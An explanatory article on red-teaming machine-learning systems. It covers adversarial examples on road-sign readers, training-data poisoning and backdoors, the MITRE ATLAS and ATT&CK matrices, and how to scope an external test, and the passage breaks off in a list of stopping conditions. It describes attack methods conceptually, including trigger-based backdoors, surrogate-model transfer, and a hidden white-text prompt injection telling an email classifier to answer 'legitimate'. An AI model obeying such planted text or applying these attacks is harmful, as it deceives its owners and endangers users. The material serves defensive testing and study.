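# Red-team testing of AI systems for data poisoning and adversarial examples, and the ATT&amp;CK-style matrices that organise it

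## What AI red teaming is and where its methods come from

AI red teaming means attacking an artificial-intelligence system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a real adversary does. The people who carry out the attack are called the red team. In the security field, much of their work concerns machine learning, which is software that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

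A tester at a carmaker might put a few stickers on a stop sign, photograph it from where the car's camera would be, and record what the car's software reads. A human driver still sees a stop sign, but the software may report a different one. *Creating an AI Red Team to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, an undated article from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, gives the example of a yield sign. NIST, the US standards institute, used the example of a speed limit sign in January 2024. Researchers have run this experiment on real signs.

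Putting stickers on a road sign to make a car misread it doesn't require breaking into the car's software. Mikel Rodriguez, who oversees MITRE's decision-science research, contrasts such attacks with cyberattacks, which insert changes into code. The stickers leave the code unchanged and exploit what the software has learned. A misreading doesn't necessarily cause an accident, since the car may also have a map or a second sensor. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand whether she is testing the sign reader or the whole car.

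### From war games to adversary emulation

The term "red team" is older than computer security. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, an early nineteenth-century tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for the Prussian army and red pieces for its enemy. In *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, Google security managers Fabian and Crisp (2023) follow the writer Micah Zenko, who dated it to the early 1960s, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the Pentagon and the red team played the Soviet Union. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) instead traces the term to the standard map symbols of NATO and the US military. Whatever the origin of the colour, red teaming took from war games the idea of an independent opponent, somebody outside the planning staff who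 plays to win and may choose a move the planners never considered.

The US military later broadened the term. In September 2003, the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* counted playing devil's advocate as red teaming, alongside playing the adversary. Majumdar and colleagues still prefer that broad sense, and treat red teaming as a critical examination of a whole project, starting with whether it needs AI at all. Security testers mostly kept to a narrower sense. *Farewell US Army's Red Team, Long Live Red Teaming*, published on the Australian defence website The Forge, quotes a cybersecurity definition of a red team as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack".

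Computer security had its own version of red teaming by the 1970s. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, described the "tiger teams" he had served on as a US Air Force officer. These teams had official approval. They logged in as legitimate users with access to a small part of the information on a machine and tried to show that they could reach the rest. In every evaluation Schell took part in, the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days.

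One of the targets was Multics, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. The tiger team got into the manufacturer's master copy and added a trap door that let anyone who knew a password skip the normal security checks. The trap door took up fewer than 10 of the system's 100,000 instructions. The manufacturer could not find it, even knowing that it existed and how it worked, and distributed it to every Multics installation. People who check a supplied machine-learning model for hidden behaviour face much the same problem, except that they have to search through learned numbers instead of readable instructions.

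Honeywell, the manufacturer, then built a new Multics computer that corrected every flaw the team had reported. The team broke in again, through a hole that the corrections had opened. Schell concluded that a failed attack proves little, because new testers tend to find holes that earlier teams missed. This still applies to any red-team result. He thought the greater danger would come once computers had improved enough that people would take "the tiger team failed" as evidence of security.

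By the 1990s penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break through a system's security controls, had become a requirement for the higher US government security ratings. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, called it "a pseudo-enemy attack by a friendly evaluation team". He wanted competent and impartial testers, and he wanted their goals in the test plan before work began, since otherwise they would squander their resources. His method has four stages. The testers:

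- propose flaws that the system might have, drawing on past experience and on gaps in its design;
- confirm or reject each one, mostly by reasoning on paper and sometimes by a live test;
- ask whether a confirmed flaw points to a wider family of flaws;
- recommend how to eliminate what they have found.

An AI tester can work the same way. She might suppose that the sign reader depends too heavily on one patch of the sign, cover that patch, and then repeat the test on other kinds of sign.

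Weissman also wrote that a threat needs opportunity, motivation and technical means, and that penetration testing deals only with the means. Adversary emulation also takes account of opportunity and motivation. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a red team modelling the goals, resources and habits of a particular attacker or type of attacker, and then behaving accordingly. Much of the material for this comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of how attackers behave against computer networks. For example, a team emulating a vandal with a roll of stickers should not use the carmaker's source code, because the vandal would not have it.

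AI red teaming also takes its written agreements and reports from current practice in computer security. Before the test, the red team and the host organisation agree on rules of engagement, which set the scope, the limits on the testers, their legal protection and the terms for publishing the results. A debrief and a written report follow the test. Sinha and colleagues treat reporting as joint work, in which the red team demonstrates the weakness and makes a fair case for how much it matters, and the host has to help develop a remedy.

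### What a machine-learning system exposes to an attacker

A road-sign reader is built from a large collection of photographs, each with a label such as "stop" or "yield". This collection is the training data. During training, a program passes the photographs through a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, and changes those numbers little by little until the function's answers mostly match the labels. The function with its final numbers is the trained model. Engineers then install it in a car, where it has to read signs that were not in the collection.

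A model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes is a classifier. For an image *x* it computes a score *s*ₖ(*x*) for every class *k*, and its answer is the class with the highest score:

ŷ(*x*) = argmaxₖ *s*ₖ(*x*)

Suppose a clean stop sign scores 0.90 for "stop" and 0.06 for "yield". An attacker can get a wrong answer by changing the image so that "yield" scores higher than "stop", even if the sign doesn't look like a yield sign to a person. The scores often look like probabilities, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

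An attacker can reach such a system at several points. Before training, they can leave corrupted material where the people who collect the data will pick it up. Fabian and Crisp give the example of someone who buys expired web domains and changes what the pages contain. Once the model exists, an insider can alter its parameters, or a stranger can upload a doctored model for others to download. When the system is in use, someone can put stickers on an object at the roadside for the camera to pick up, without needing access to a computer. Anyone who can send many queries and read the outputs can also learn something about the model.

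| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An attack on a finished model through its inputs; an input altered for this purpose is an adversarial example | Stickers cause a sign reader to take a stop sign for a yield sign |
| Data poisoning | Corrupting the data a model learns from so that the trained model misbehaves | Someone slips photographs of stop signs with the label "speed limit" into the training data |
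| Backdoor | A hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears in the input | An essay grader gives the top mark to any essay that contains the word "Serendipity" |
| White-box access | Testing with full knowledge of the model's internals | The carmaker gives the tester the model file |
| Black-box access | Testing only through inputs and outputs | The tester can submit photographs and read the answers |
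| Attack success rate | The share of attempts in which the attack achieves its stated goal | The software misreads the sign in 30 of 50 photographs, a rate of 60% |

Poisoning and backdoors overlap because poisoning is one way to create a backdoor. Fabian and Crisp give two versions of their essay grader example. In one, a student finds that the developers left the model unprotected and trains it for a few more rounds to reward the trigger word. In the other, an attacker poisons the training data by editing the essays so that the word appears in all those with the top grade, and the developers then train the backdoor into the model themselves. Poisoning can also do damage without a trigger. NIST gives the example of a chatbot that learns to use inappropriate language because somebody planted many instances of it in the conversation records used for training.

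The methods a tester can use depend on her access to the model. With white-box access, she can use the model's internals to calculate how to change each pixel to push the answer in the wrong direction. With black-box access she cannot do that directly, but she can build the attack on a stand-in, called a surrogate model, and then try it on the target, so keeping a model secret doesn't fully protect it. Fabian and Crisp describe how an attacker could use this method to get forbidden photographs past a social network's filter, and they note that attacks transfer reasonably well from one model to another. Schell had observed in 1979 that an attacker could perfect a method on a similar computer of his own before he touched the target.

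An attack success rate is hard to interpret unless the tester has stated the goal. Making software fail to read a stop sign is easier than making it read the stop sign as a speed limit sign, so the same 50 photographs can give two very different rates. Drawing on work on chatbots, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that the rate applies to the session in which the testers measured it and may not be repeatable. They suggest repeating runs to get a rough benchmark, and they advise against comparing different applications by this rate alone.

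### How these tests differ from penetration testing

A penetration tester who finds a hole in a web server can usually send the same request again and get the same result. According to SC World, a trade publication for security staff, AI systems' outputs vary between identical requests, and an attack that works once may fail the next time. This is true of chatbots, which usually choose their words partly at random, but it fits image classifiers less well. A typical classifier returns the same scores whenever it receives exactly the same file, and Fabian and Crisp accordingly describe the wrong output from an adversarial example as deterministic.

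The results of an attack on a road sign vary with the light, the distance and the camera angle. Results can also vary between training runs. Two runs on the same data can start from different random numbers and produce slightly different models, so a poisoned dataset may corrupt one more than the other. In both cases, the tester has to repeat the attack and report how often it succeeds. Sinha and colleagues recommend randomised tests under varied environmental conditions.

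Flaws in AI systems are also often harder to trace. Ordinary vulnerabilities tend to come from an isolated mistake, such as a program that fails to check its input, which a programmer can find and correct. When a sign reader misreads a stickered sign, the fault lies in the numbers that training produced, even though every instruction may run as its programmers intended. It is often hard to say which numbers are responsible or why. Sinha and colleagues concede that closed-source software can be just as opaque to an outsider, but a learned model is often opaque to its own developers as well.

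This makes repair harder. According to SC World, the owner often cannot remove such a weakness without retraining the model or redesigning the system around it. Sinha and colleagues go further and class adversarial examples as "unpatchable" vulnerabilities, because more than a decade of research on image classifiers has brought little progress. NIST also knows of no foolproof defence. Conventional computing has flaws that cannot be fully fixed too, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and Schell's tiger team once judged a command-and-control computer to be beyond practical repair. In such cases engineers block the known attacks, make new ones harder and add further layers of protection. A carmaker could likewise check the sign reader's answer against a map. Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to report the weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate instance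 of it. An owner who reads such a report is less likely to think that blocking one pattern of stickers has solved the problem.

Some findings have ordinary remedies. Fabian and Crisp stress that tightly restricting access to data and models does much to protect against poisoning and backdoors.

People disagree about whether AI red teaming is a separate discipline. SC World holds that the standard sequence of a penetration test does not carry over, because a model offers nothing comparable to taking control of a machine. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming, since real attackers look for the weakest link, whether it is a model or a password. They cite a comparison of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the preparatory stages of an engagement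 or an attack on the conventional software around the model. Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, because much commercial testing is never published. Still, the argument for joint teams is stronger when the target is a complete product. One of Fabian and Crisp's own examples is an attacker who steals a model by phishing an engineer and copying the file, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

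### Two meanings of one name

Since about 2023, many people have instead used "AI red teaming" to mean conversing with a chatbot to see whether it can be made to produce harmful or false text. Majumdar and colleagues quote one such definition, in which participants interact with a language model "to help uncover incorrect or harmful behaviors". Participants may need no technical skill, and the harm may fall on the user or the public without damaging the system's owner. A security red team, by contrast, starts from an adversary with a goal and tests whether the adversary can reach it.

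The security sense of AI red teaming predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already proposed red-team exercises in adversarial machine learning, the field that studies attacks on learning systems. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT came out, few people in AI had heard of red teaming unless they came from the military or cybersecurity. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what they call the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then. A US executive order also used the term, requiring developers to share the results of red-team safety tests. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) records that the order has since been rescinded, and calls the meaning of the term "fuzzy". Some authors also use the term for testers' AI-assisted attacks on ordinary computer systems.

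*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) offers a practical set of questions to ask about any exercise called red teaming: what is being tested, against which threat model, which vulnerability the testers are looking for, how they will judge success, and whether somebody else could repeat the work. In the stop sign example, the test targets the sign reader, and the threat model is a passer-by with stickers and no access to the software. The vulnerability is a misreading, and the measure of success is the attack success rate over an agreed set of photographs. Somebody else could repeat the work if the tester wrote down the conditions.

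Google's July 2023 report, by Fabian and Crisp, appeared as the two meanings were merging. It lists six kinds of attack that the company's AI red team considered realistic: prompt attacks, extraction of training data, backdoors, adversarial examples, data poisoning and theft of the model. One example of a prompt attack shows why the report could group such attacks with the older techniques. A web mail service uses a language model to classify messages as "phishing" or "legitimate", and a phisher adds a paragraph in white text, invisible to the reader, that instructs the model to answer "legitimate". This is a form of evasion, in which an altered input causes a classifier to give the wrong answer.

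Fabian and Crisp used "red teaming" for simulating a whole attack by someone with a specific goal, and "adversarial testing" for narrower work, such as searching for individual prompts that produce bad results. They wanted engineering teams to do the adversarial testing themselves. Common usage has not kept this distinction. Their list of attacks is also dated, and SC World now adds attacks through the outside tools and data sources that developers connect to their models. Most of the report's examples are imagined scenarios, and it gives no figures for how often any of the six attacks worked against Google's own products.

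## How ATT&amp;CK and ATLAS break an attack into steps

A red team testing a carmaker's road-sign reader has to tell the carmaker what it plans to do and, afterwards, what it did. Shared names for the steps of an attack make both easier. Security staff commonly take the names for attacks on ordinary computer networks from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) catalogues attacks on AI systems and follows the ATT&CK pattern.

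ATT&CK and ATLAS require different kinds of evidence. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". For ATLAS, MITRE also accepts realistic demonstrations by AI red teams and security groups, and some entries rest only on academic research. A tester can therefore find attacks in ATLAS that no criminal is known to have tried.

### Reading the matrix

Each catalogue is a matrix, or large table. Its columns are tactics, the attacker's aims at each step. The cells under each tactic are techniques, the general methods for achieving that aim, and some techniques are divided into sub-techniques. ATT&CK has separate matrices for company networks, mobile phones and industrial control systems. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the company-network matrix has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques.

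Suppose the tester has the carmaker's model file and uses it to calculate where stickers would do most harm. In ATLAS, the tactic is AI Attack Staging, the technique is Craft Adversarial Data, and the sub-technique is White-Box Optimization. The procedure is exactly how she carried out the attack, including which photographs she started from, the largest sticker size she allowed, and which software she ran. The matrix has no cells for procedures, but somebody who wants to repeat her attack needs the procedure, because one technique covers many different experiments.

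MITRE attaches mitigations and case studies to the techniques. A mitigation is a defensive measure, and MITRE explains in a line or two how it helps against each technique. A case study breaks an incident or an experiment into numbered steps. For each step, MITRE records the technique, the tactic it served, what happened, and which step came next.

One case study in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July release, describes how researchers from the security company Skyld extracted AI models from the Google Photos app. They identified the machine-learning framework the app used (Discovery) and gathered the model files (Collection). They then recovered the files, intercepting the encrypted ones as the app loaded them (Exfiltration), which gave them the complete models (AI Model Access). Exfiltration came before AI Model Access in this attack, although Exfiltration is the fifteenth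 column of the matrix and AI Model Access is the fourth. The columns run roughly from preparation to damage, but an attacker can skip some of them or take them in another order.

### One entry in full: Training Data Poisoning

Entry AML.T0020 was called "Poison Training Data" for years and is now called "Training Data Poisoning". In the July 2026 file it reads as follows.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
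| Identifier | AML.T0020 |
| Description | Manipulating the data used to train or fine-tune a model, in order to influence how the model behaves |
| Tactic | Persistence |
| Platforms | Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI |
| Maturity | Realized |
| Sub-techniques | None |
| ATT&CK counterpart | None |
| Dates | Created 13 May 2021, modified 31 July 2026 |

The full description covers attackers who add, remove or change samples, alter labels, or interfere with how an organisation collects data and feedback. They may do this during a model's initial training or during fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. The poisoning may cause errors on chosen inputs, worse performance overall, biased or unsafe behaviour, or a backdoor. An attacker can break into the training pipeline or plant a poisoned dataset with a supplier. ATLAS has a separate technique for the supplier route, AI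 Supply Chain Compromise.

MITRE puts poisoning under Persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold, rather than under Initial Access or Impact, where a newcomer might look for it. It does so because the behaviour can stay in the trained model after the poisoned data has been removed. If a carmaker's sign-reading model has already learned from bad photographs, deleting them doesn't repair it.

The platform field lists the kinds of system the technique applies to. A sign reader is predictive AI, which assigns an input to a class or predicts a value. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI can also take actions through software tools. Entries with the platform "Enterprise" concern the organisation and its ordinary computers.

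MITRE introduced the maturity label in September 2025, and its *Updates* (2025) defines the levels. Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means a red team or a similar exercise has made it work on a realistic AI system, and Realized means a real attacker has used it in an incident.

Training Data Poisoning has a single label, "Realized", for all three platforms. The label means that someone has poisoned training data in a real attack, but not necessarily in one against a model that reads road signs.

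A technique's maturity label can also differ from those of its sub-techniques. Manipulate AI Model is labelled Realized, but only one of its four sub-techniques is, Embed Malware, which hides ordinary malicious code in a model file. Poison AI Model, which changes the model's learned numbers, is only Demonstrated. A buyer who fears a backdoor in a supplied model should use the sub-technique's label. MITRE's description of Poison AI Model also includes training on poisoned data, so two careful testers could file the same attack under different entries with different maturity labels.

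The mitigations for AML.T0020 include recording where each dataset came from and keeping a "bill of materials", a list of an AI system's components. Another is a red-team exercise in which testers add controlled poisoned records to a representative data pipeline to see whether the organisation's checks catch them.

### The sixteen tactics

The July 2026 file has 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. The technique counts in the table below add up to 111 because eight techniques appear under more than one tactic.

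| Column | Tactic | The attacker's aim | ATT&CK identifier | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning | TA0043 | 8 |
| 2 | Resource Development | Make, buy or steal what the attack needs | TA0042 | 10 |
| 3 | Initial Access | Get a first foothold in the system | TA0001 | 7 |
| 4 | AI Model Access | Reach the model, fully or in part | None | 4 |
| 5 | Execution | Run malicious code | TA0002 | 6 |
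| 6 | Persistence | Keep the foothold | TA0003 | 9 |
| 7 | Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions | TA0004 | 4 |
| 8 | Defense Evasion | Avoid detection | TA0005 | 15 |
| 9 | Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | TA0006 | 7 |
| 10 | Discovery | Learn about the AI environment | TA0007 | 9 |
| 11 | Lateral Movement | Move to other systems | TA0008 | 3 |
| 12 | Collection | Gather models, data and related information | TA0009 | 4 |
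| 13 | AI Attack Staging | Tailor the attack to the target | None | 6 |
| 14 | Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems | TA0011 | 4 |
| 15 | Exfiltration | Get stolen material out | TA0010 | 6 |
| 16 | Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data, or erode confidence in them | TA0040 | 9 |

Reconnaissance and Resource Development are mostly preparation. Someone planning to attack a sign reader might read the carmaker's research papers to learn what kind of model it uses, then download a similar public model and a collection of sign photographs.

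Initial Access covers the ways into the system, such as a stolen account or a tampered dataset from a supplier. Most of the columns after it come from network attacks. They matter to an attacker who wants to get from an engineer's laptop to the model registry, where a company keeps its finished models. That attacker may have to steal a password, gain higher permissions, find the registry and move across to it without setting off an alarm. Someone who fools a model by putting stickers on an object doesn't need these steps.

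Collection and Exfiltration cover finding and removing valuable material, which may be the model itself. Impact is the damage at the end, which includes causing wrong answers, overloading a model with requests, and running up the owner's computing bill.

The technique Evade AI Model appears under three tactics. The tactic is Initial Access when someone fools a face-recognition lock, Defense Evasion when someone gets a malicious file past an AI malware detector, and Impact in the stop sign example, where the misreading is itself the harm. A report that gives only the technique leaves out what the attacker was trying to achieve.

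### Why AI needed two extra tactics

AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging have no counterpart in ATT&CK. In a network attack, gaining access usually means getting somewhere the owner doesn't want you to be. A model may be open to anyone, and an attacker can do a lot with the access that every customer has. MITRE therefore made reaching the model a step in its own right, with four techniques:

- sending queries through an interface for programmers;
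- using a product that has the model inside it;
- changing the physical surroundings from which the system collects its data;
- holding the complete model.

The last of these gives white-box access. The vandal's stickers are an example of the third, Physical Environment Access, which ATLAS labels Demonstrated. An ATT&CK-style plan that began with a break-in would leave out the vandal, who never touches the carmaker's computers.

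In AI Attack Staging, the attacker tailors an attack to a particular model. Like Resource Development, this is preparation, but it draws on the attacker's knowledge of the target and access to it. The techniques include building a surrogate model (ATLAS calls it a proxy model), crafting adversarial data, and checking that the attack works. More recently added techniques include using generative AI to produce deepfakes and malicious commands.

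One practical reason staging matters, according to MITRE, is that attackers can do some of it offline, where it is difficult to stop. They can test stickers on their own copy of a model, or with very few queries to the real one, and wait for a convenient day to use them. They may also need to check an attack only once before using it on many devices that run the same model. For a carmaker with the same sign reader in every car, a lack of suspicious queries is therefore weak evidence that nobody is preparing an attack. The tester should record her staging in detail, including how many queries she needed, because the carmaker's logs may show little of it.

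### From 30 techniques to 101

ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE published with Microsoft and other organisations in October 2020. It had 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 15 case studies in October 2021, according to MITRE's release notes for that month (*October 2021*, 2021). By September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, gives 84 techniques for November 2025, and the July 2026 ATLAS data file lists 101.

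ATLAS gained 35 techniques in the ten months after September 2025, almost as many as the 36 it had gained in the previous four years. The number of case studies has also grown. Their identifiers now reach at least AML.CS0063, but the highest number may not match the total, because the technique numbering has gaps and the case-study numbering may too.

ATLAS has 16 tactics, the same number as in October 2021, when 14 of them were direct imports from ATT&CK. The creation dates in the current file suggest that MITRE has since replaced those imports with its own AI versions: ten in January 2022, two in October 2023, Command and Control in April 2024 and Lateral Movement in October 2025. This would explain why the September 2025 release had only 15 tactics.

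Much of ATLAS's recent growth concerns AI agents, which are systems that let a model act through tools, such as by sending email or running code. MITRE developed new agent entries with Zenity, a company that sells security for such systems, and Vectra AI counts 14 new agent techniques in October 2025. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies to Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 with its member companies. MITRE also moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

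The new material includes Agentic Resource Consumption, in which an attacker's text leads an agent to make pointless, resource-heavy tool calls. In its description of Lateral Movement, MITRE also identifies agents as valuable targets, because they often have more permissions than an ordinary user account.

Little of this helps someone testing a sign reader. Physical Environment Access, Verify Attack and Training Data Poisoning all date from May 2021. The tester can use the platform field to set aside entries that apply only to generative or agentic systems, provided the car has no such system connected to its sign reader.

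### How the two catalogues drift apart

In April 2026, version 19 of ATT&CK split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Broadly, Stealth is hiding from the defences, and Defense Impairment is weakening them or switching them off. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), Stealth kept the old identifier, TA0005, and Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112.

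Three months later, the ATLAS file still had a single Defense Evasion tactic with a link to TA0005. That link now leads to Stealth, which covers only part of the ATLAS tactic. Defense Evasion is also the largest column in ATLAS, with 15 techniques. It includes disguising a malicious instruction as business text, which is close to Stealth. It also includes tampering with an agent's settings, which would fit Defense Impairment better if those were security settings. A team that combines both catalogues in one plan has to sort such techniques by hand.

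MITRE may well correct this minor mismatch, but others are likely because it updates the two catalogues on different schedules. ATT&CK has its main releases in April and October, while ATLAS changes every month, so a six-month test could begin under one set of names and end under another. The test plan should therefore state which release of each catalogue it uses, such as "ATT&CK v19" and "ATLAS 2026.07", and the team should keep to those releases until the report is finished.

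The two catalogues have also begun to overlap in subject. ATT&CK v20, which MITRE released on 13 October 2026, adds "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques to the company-network matrix. It also adds a campaign (ATT&CK's term for a set of related intrusions) covering an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The April release already included what SCYTHE, a security vendor, calls "a notable AI-orchestrated campaign".

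ATLAS began with attacks on AI systems, but it now also includes some attacks that use AI as a tool, such as relaying commands to a hacked computer through a public chatbot. The target of an AI-assisted breach may be an ordinary network, so the old rule of thumb that ATT&CK covers networks and ATLAS covers AI is no longer quite accurate.

### One poisoning attack in three schemes

ATLAS is one of several ways to classify attacks on AI. NIST publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, most recently in a 2025 edition. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes lists of the ten most important risks in various kinds of software.

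Suppose an attacker adds photographs of stop signs to a public dataset. Each sign has a small yellow square on it, and each photograph is labelled "speed limit". A carmaker trains its sign-recognition model on the dataset. The model works normally on other signs, but it classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign.

In ATLAS, this attack is a chain of entries. Planting the dataset is AI Supply Chain Compromise, under Initial Access. The corrupted photographs are Training Data Poisoning, under Persistence. Later putting a yellow square on a real sign is Physical Environment Access, and the misreading is Evade AI Model, under Impact. A carmaker can go through the chain and look for where it could have stopped the attack.

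NIST classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The example is a backdoor poisoning attack on predictive AI during training. Its goal is an integrity violation, meaning the system gives wrong answers that suit the attacker but otherwise appears to work. The attacker needs control over part of the training data and, later, over some of the inputs. NIST distinguishes backdoor poisoning from targeted poisoning, which causes errors on particular inputs without a trigger, and from availability poisoning, which makes the model worse overall. AML.T0020 covers all three and has no sub-techniques, so the carmaker can't tell which one the tester tried from a report that cites only the ATLAS identifier.

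OWASP's lists are the least detailed of the three schemes. The 2025 list for applications built on large language models, such as chatbots, has an entry called Data and Model Poisoning (LLM04), which covers the same mechanism. The older draft list for machine learning in general fits a sign reader better, and its entry is Data Poisoning Attack (ML02). Both lists give developers advice on prevention, so they are more useful to a carmaker's programmers who want to know what to fix than to a red team planning the order of its steps.

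A tester can use more than one scheme in the same report. ATLAS is the best for describing the sequence of steps in an attack, and the tester can add the NIST class to specify the kind of poisoning.

### The limits of a catalogue

ATLAS does not estimate how likely an attack is. A technique marked Realized may rest on a single incident, and one marked Feasible may be cheap enough for anyone to try now. Whether somebody will put stickers on a particular stop sign depends on who passes it and what they would gain, so the tester has to account for that in her threat model. OWASP does rank its risks, but the ranking is a general judgement by the lists' contributors and is not specific to any carmaker.

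The contents also depend on what people report, so an attack may be missing from the matrix only because nobody has submitted it. Victims may keep an incident quiet, and researchers are more likely to publish an attack that worked than one that failed. Contributors also have their own concerns. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their part in Secure AI. Many are banks, security companies and technology firms, and none makes cars, which may partly explain why ATLAS's coverage of agents has grown so much faster than its coverage of cameras.

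An entry also does not show that an attack works on a given system. Even a case study can contain steps that nobody carried out. The Skyld researchers extracted models from Google Photos, but the case study also includes later steps in which the models "could enable" adversarial examples and those examples could degrade face and object detection. MITRE words these steps as possibilities but gives each a technique and a place in the chain, as it does for the steps that took place. A reader who copies only the list of techniques would count the possible steps as results too.

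Defenders of the matrices can answer these objections by saying that the matrices are meant to give people a shared vocabulary. MITRE calls ATT&CK a "common language". *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an assessment by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that teams without such a vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise. It suggests using ATLAS for threat modelling. The catalogue suits this use because a tester can go down the columns and ask whether her imagined attacker could use each technique, and she will probably find some she would have forgotten. MITRE also publishes the data in a format for the ATT&CK Navigator, a web tool where teams can annotate the matrix. The identifiers help when names change. For example, AML.T0020 still leads to the right entry although MITRE has renamed it.

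The reply is much weaker when a supplier offers the number of techniques it has tested as proof that its model is safe. Two teams can truthfully report testing AML.T0020 even if one mislabelled ten photographs in a toy dataset and the other spent a month trying to get a backdoor past a carmaker's real data checks.

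## Commissioning an external test: goals, access and permission

What a red-team test can show depends largely on decisions the client makes before the attack begins. For example, a company that sells road-sign recognition software to carmakers might hire an external red team to attack the software. If the contract only requires the team to test whether the software is "robust to adversarial attack", the team could fulfil it by running one easy attack and reporting the result.

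OWASP's *AI security testing* sets out the order of the work. The client and the tester agree on objectives and scope, study the system, identify the threats and design attack scenarios before the tester runs any attacks. Afterwards they assess the risks, plan repairs and retest the repaired system. The supplier should pay for the retest from the original budget, or it may never find out whether its repair worked.

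### From a feared harm to four tests

The supplier should first identify the harm it wants to prevent, because all sign-reading software makes some mistakes and a tester can always find one. Suppose it fears that, as a car approaches a stop sign, the software will report a speed limit sign for long enough to delay braking. That harm determines which sign the tester alters, which wrong answer counts and how long the error has to last. A supplier that feared a competitor copying its model would need a different test. OWASP lists model theft alongside evasion and model poisoning among the main threats to predictive AI.

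The next decision is whom the tester should imitate. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows, can touch and can spend. The supplier might write one for two people:

| | Roadside vandal | Dataset contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Passing cars to misread one stop sign | The finished model to misread any stop sign with a certain mark on it |
| Knows | Roughly what kind of model such cars use | That the supplier downloads a particular public dataset |
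| Can touch | The front of the sign | A few hundred photographs in the dataset, and later a real sign |
| Can spend | An evening and the price of some stickers | Several weeks of spare time and a home computer |

The tester can now go through the 101 techniques in the July 2026 release of ATLAS and cross out those that neither attacker could use or that wouldn't lead to the harm. The tester can cross out stealing passwords and moving between office computers, because neither attacker breaks into the supplier's network, and techniques against chatbots and agents, because the product contains neither.

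Model theft is harder to rule out. A vandal more patient than the table assumes could buy a used car, extract the model and calculate where to put the stickers. To cover this case cheaply, the supplier can assume the theft has succeeded and give the tester the model file instead of paying her to extract it.

Four tests remain:

1. Using the model file, alter digital photographs of stop signs until the software reports a speed limit sign.
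2. Put stickers on real signs and photograph them from the positions a car's camera would pass through.
3. Add mislabelled photographs to a private copy of the training data, see whether the supplier's checks catch them, and train a model on whatever gets through.
4. Examine the ready-made model that the supplier bought as a starting point, in case someone poisoned the data it learned from.

The document should still list each technique the supplier crossed out, with the reason. In its advice on testing AI agents, OWASP tells testers to report untested threats explicitly and to treat gaps in coverage as findings. The same advice suits a sign reader, because a carmaker can then see from the report that nobody tried to steal a password, and won't assume that an attempt failed.

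A threat model can also be wrong, and a tester who may run only the four agreed tests can't find the attacks it left out. One solution is to reserve perhaps a fifth of her time for attacks she chooses herself, within the same limits.

### Scope, budget and stopping conditions

The supplier has to say which parts of the product the tester may attack, and it can only give permission for what it controls. It owns the training pipeline and the model but not the public dataset, so the poisoned photographs must stay in a private copy, where nobody else will train on them. The tester should put the stickers on the supplier's own signs, on private ground, because altering a sign on a public road could endanger drivers.

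The camera should be the type that carmakers install, because another lens might blur a sticker that the real one would show clearly. The map check and the braking software belong to the carmaker, so the supplier needs the carmaker's written agreement to test the whole car.

The supplier should also freeze the version under test. OWASP advises testers to use the same model version and configuration as in production. For AI agents, it also advises confirming that defences work under normal conditions before attacking them. For the sign reader, that means photographing the clean signs first. If the software already misreads a clean stop sign at 60 metres in the rain, testers can't attribute an error under the same conditions to the stickers.

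Srivastava and colleagues describe manual red teaming as slow and costly, and say it needs skilled staff and extensive planning. Testing more conditions also raises the cost. Three sticker designs at five distances, four angles and three kinds of light make 180 combinations, and ten photographs of each make 1,800. A poisoning test with four amounts of corrupted data and five training runs for each amount requires 20 trained models. When money is short, it is better for the supplier to drop a sticker design or an amount of poison than to cut repetitions, because results vary between training runs.

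A test normally stops when the tester has run the agreed number of attempts or spent the budget. The contract also needs conditions for stopping early:

- an attack affects a system outside the agreed scope;
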